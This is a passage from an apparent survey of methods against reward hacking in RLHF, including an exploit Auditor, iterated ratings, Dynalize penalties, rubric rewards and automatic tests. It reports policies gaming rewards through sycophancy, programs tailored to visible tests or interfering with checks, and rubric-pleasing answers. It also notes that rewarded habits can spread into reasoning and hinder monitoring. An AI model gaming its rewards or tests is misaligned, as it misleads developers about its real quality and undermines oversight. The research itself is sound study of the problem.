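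The internal numbers contain information that the final score loses. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The Auditor gave the good answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which read the text, separated the two groups less clearly, at 0.78 and 0.34.

They compared the method with several others in three settings. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Gamed programs pass the tests visible to the model but do not solve the problem.

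| Training | Sycophantic answers | Helpfulness score | Summary length (tokens) | Gamed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble (average score) | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
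| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness while removing most of the added sycophancy. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less, perhaps because the policy could then learn new ones. The ensemble in this comparison used the plain average, so the table doesn't show how well the more cautious rules would have worked.

The Auditor is fixed during the main training, and it has learned only the kinds of exploit that its Hacker found. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can cope because an ordinary policy doesn't try to evade it. They also acknowledge that faults in the comparisons may need a different remedy. Automatic measures and GPT-4-class models supplied all the verdicts.

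Their results also suggest that learning one exploit can make a model more likely to use others. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only to game programs rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. This fits Anthropic's November 2025 study, which found that reward hacking can lead to misbehaviour in other settings.

### Fresh ratings of the policy's own answers

All these repairs use comparisons the developer already has. Developers can also collect new comparisons between the policy's latest answers, which give the reward model examples of the kinds of text it would otherwise have to extrapolate to. For example, if half of a policy's answers have become lists, raters will soon see many pairs in which a plain paragraph is better than a list.

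Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times, with a gold model as the rater. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then fitted a new reward model to these comparisons and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

In the first round, true reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive at similar distances. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, but for most versions the improvement levelled off after the third. Every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

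The most successful version pooled the comparisons from every round, and did better partly because it had more data. A version that used only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh ratings help even when the amount of data stays the same. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, although combining them became more useful with larger reward models.

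Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, because its answers had become less varied, which left fewer alternatives for training to reinforce.

The tenfold gain that Gao and colleagues' formula implied for ten rounds therefore looks optimistic. That gain depends on each round continuing from the last, and restarting loses the progress from earlier rounds.

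A gold model also applies the same standard in every round. Fresh comparisons from human raters would correct the reward model's mistaken guesses about what people like, but they would repeat any mistakes that people make themselves. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer in one round, they will probably prefer it in the next.

### Writing new penalties during training

Collecting ratings takes time, and a policy can learn bad behaviour within a few dozen training steps. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues proposed Dynalize, a method that uses a language model to watch for such behaviour during training, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

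Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the answers that training is about to reinforce, and describes at most one new habit as a penalty. The habit has to appear in answers to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list of active penalties, and the training reward becomes

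reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the answer triggers

For example, a reply that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, less than a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it. In every other respect, the reward model's score still determines what counts as a good answer.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks where no program can check the result. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. The policy was a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, and each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 answers per step.

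They measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories:

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

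When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward model score kept rising while its benchmark score peaked and then fell. With Dynalize, the final version scored higher on the benchmark than the best version from ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. Benchmark scores under Dynalize also fell from their peak, but by much less.

The habits were often harmless in a single answer. In counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% under ordinary training. It also grew at first under Dynalize, until a penalty for it was added. In creative writing, almost every story from the ordinary policy contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

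By the end of ordinary training, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had identified, with an average of more than four per reply. Replies from the model trained with Dynalize averaged fewer than two. This count favours Dynalize because its training penalised those same habits, so the benchmarks are better evidence. About half of the improvement on MindEval came from one of its five scales, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated formulas. Scores on the other four scales, including clinical competence and ethical conduct, improved less.

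Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model scores only the answer. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59% under ordinary training. The policy predicts its answer partly from this reasoning, so rewarded habits can pass between the two. This could make it harder for developers to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

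Baldo and colleagues then checked whether longer conversations would expose the habits. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model was given the earlier ones, so a run of replies that all begin with "Okay" should score worse than a single reply. But the benchmark score still rose and then fell under ordinary training, while Dynalize kept it high.

Their most informative test was to retrain the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring answer that had none of the known habits with an answer that had at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. When they ran ordinary training against the new reward model, its score again rose throughout while the benchmark result improved and then declined, and most of the habits Dynalize found this time were different. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons had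 gone from 78.5% to 78.6%, so they could not have predicted the decline from that figure.

The result suggests that a developer can't fix a reward model once and then optimise against it indefinitely. But it comes from one task and one round of retraining, and Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds made their reward models steadily harder to exploit.

Dynalize can't prevent a habit that hasn't yet appeared, and the most common habits never disappeared completely. It also depends on a language model to recognise undesirable behaviour. A repeated opening word is easy to spot across several answers, but answers that are each convincingly wrong in a different way may not form a pattern.

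### Model judges and written principles

Other proposals drop human comparisons. In one common approach, a language model compares or scores answers according to written principles, such as "prefer the answer that corrects a factual mistake politely". The model doesn't get tired or rush through long answers, and anyone can read the principles and change them.

The judge can still favour a confident tone or a polished style, and it has no better access than a person to hidden facts, such as a failed booking. The principles can also cause harm, as the instruction to value social harmony did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments.

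In practice, several biases usually act at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a known bias to a model judge before they train a policy against it. They can then pinpoint when hacking starts by seeing when the judge's reward separates from the intended one. This method also lets them compare how easily policies discover different biases and how readily they exploit them. The experiments reproduce the hacking reliably, which shows that policies can learn to exploit a bias in a model judge much as they do in a reward model. Because the added bias is artificial, the experiments don't measure how large natural biases are.

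### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of specific criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual reward, in which a model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion and the policy earns

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for advice about a baby's fever has three criteria. The answer should ask the baby's age (weight 3), name the signs that need urgent care (weight 5) and give a safe dose of medicine (weight 2). An answer that meets the first two gets 8 out of 10 points, a score of 0.8. Scoring this way leaves less room for a vague good impression to raise the score, because a warm tone can't make up for a missing warning sign.

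But the score doesn't reflect anything the rubric's writers left out. An answer could meet all three criteria and still recommend a useless test, or list the urgent signs only after two pages of reassurance. Judges can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' answers, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

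*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two weaknesses. In some cases, the training judge gave credit for criteria that stronger judges marked as unmet, an error that a better judge reduces. To see what problems remained with a strong judge, the paper used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare a policy trained with one on medical questions against the original model.

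These judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The policy had learned to satisfy the rubric while writing answers that the same kind of judge rated worse overall. No doctors took part, and judges without a rubric have biases too, so it isn't certain that the answers were medically worse. But a gap this large shows that an accurate judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric.

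*Rubric Dropout* checks for the other weakness during training. Every 20 steps, it scores the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and tracks how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when the stronger judge marks it as unmet. The paper notes that the stronger judge is not "ground truth" either.

To reduce hacking, the method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step. A stock sentence included only to satisfy one criterion then earns no reward when that criterion is left out. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such remedies don't fix the faults in the rubric itself, and aims to fix them before training begins. The two approaches can complement each other, because random omission can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, and a repaired rubric may still have weaknesses that only training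 reveals.

### Automatic tests

An automatic test of a mathematical answer or a program isn't affected by tone, length or flattery, and it doesn't have to extrapolate to unfamiliar styles. This is probably why, as Baldo and colleagues note, optimisation can run much longer against such tests than against preference reward models.

Such tests can't replace ratings for counselling or stories. Even where a test exists, it may check only part of the task, as the two simple tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

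Policies can also game the tests directly. In Beigi and colleagues' programming task, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of gamed programs from 3.8% to 56.9%. These programs were tailored to the visible tests or interfered with the checks. A learned reward model also scored the programs, so this figure doesn't show how often a policy would game the tests if they alone determined its reward.

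It is also unclear how much real ability declined in that experiment. Beigi and colleagues say that true performance collapsed below its starting level, but in their main results the pass rate on hidden tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%. Both could be true if they refer to different measures or different points in training.

Hidden tests make tailoring harder because the policy can't fit its program to cases it hasn't seen. A developer can also write more tests and prevent the policy from changing them. Automatic tests are easier to repair than a reward model because ordinary software engineers can do this work without guessing what people prefer.

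### How severe were the trials?

The claims for these methods rest on very different trials. The table leaves out the rubric studies, where model judges also gave the verdicts.

| Method | Who or what judged the results | How far optimisation went |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles (Coste and colleagues) | Gold model | Best-of-12,500, and 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning |
| Ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 | Best-of-64, and reinforcement learning at several values of β |
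| Bayesian reward model (Duan and colleagues) | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1, and two experts on 50 pairs | One pass through 20,000 prompts |
| Auditor (Beigi and colleagues) | Automatic measures and GPT-4-class models | Long enough for ordinary training to show clear hacking |
| Repeated ratings (Wolf and colleagues) | Gold model | Four rounds of 6,000 steps, beyond 200 nats |
| Dynalize (Baldo and colleagues) | Benchmarks | 200 steps, about 100,000 answers |

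The strongest claim, that an ensemble can practically eliminate overoptimisation, comes from an experiment in which a gold model stood in for human raters. Researchers can optimise heavily at little expense with a gold model, but they can't use it to detect faults that people themselves would reward. Benchmarks measure something closer to the intended task, though a policy could improve on one without becoming more useful to patients or readers.

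The amounts of optimisation pressure are also hard to compare. Wolf and colleagues' policies moved much further in nats than best-of-12,500 could, but such distances aren't comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Counting training steps doesn't solve this, because the number of steps also depends heavily on the learning rate and batch size.

A fairer trial would train the same policy with each method until its quality began to fall, as judged by people with enough time and information to check the answers. Training would also have to continue well past the point where the developer would normally stop, because a method that delays the decline looks the same in a short run as one that prevents it.
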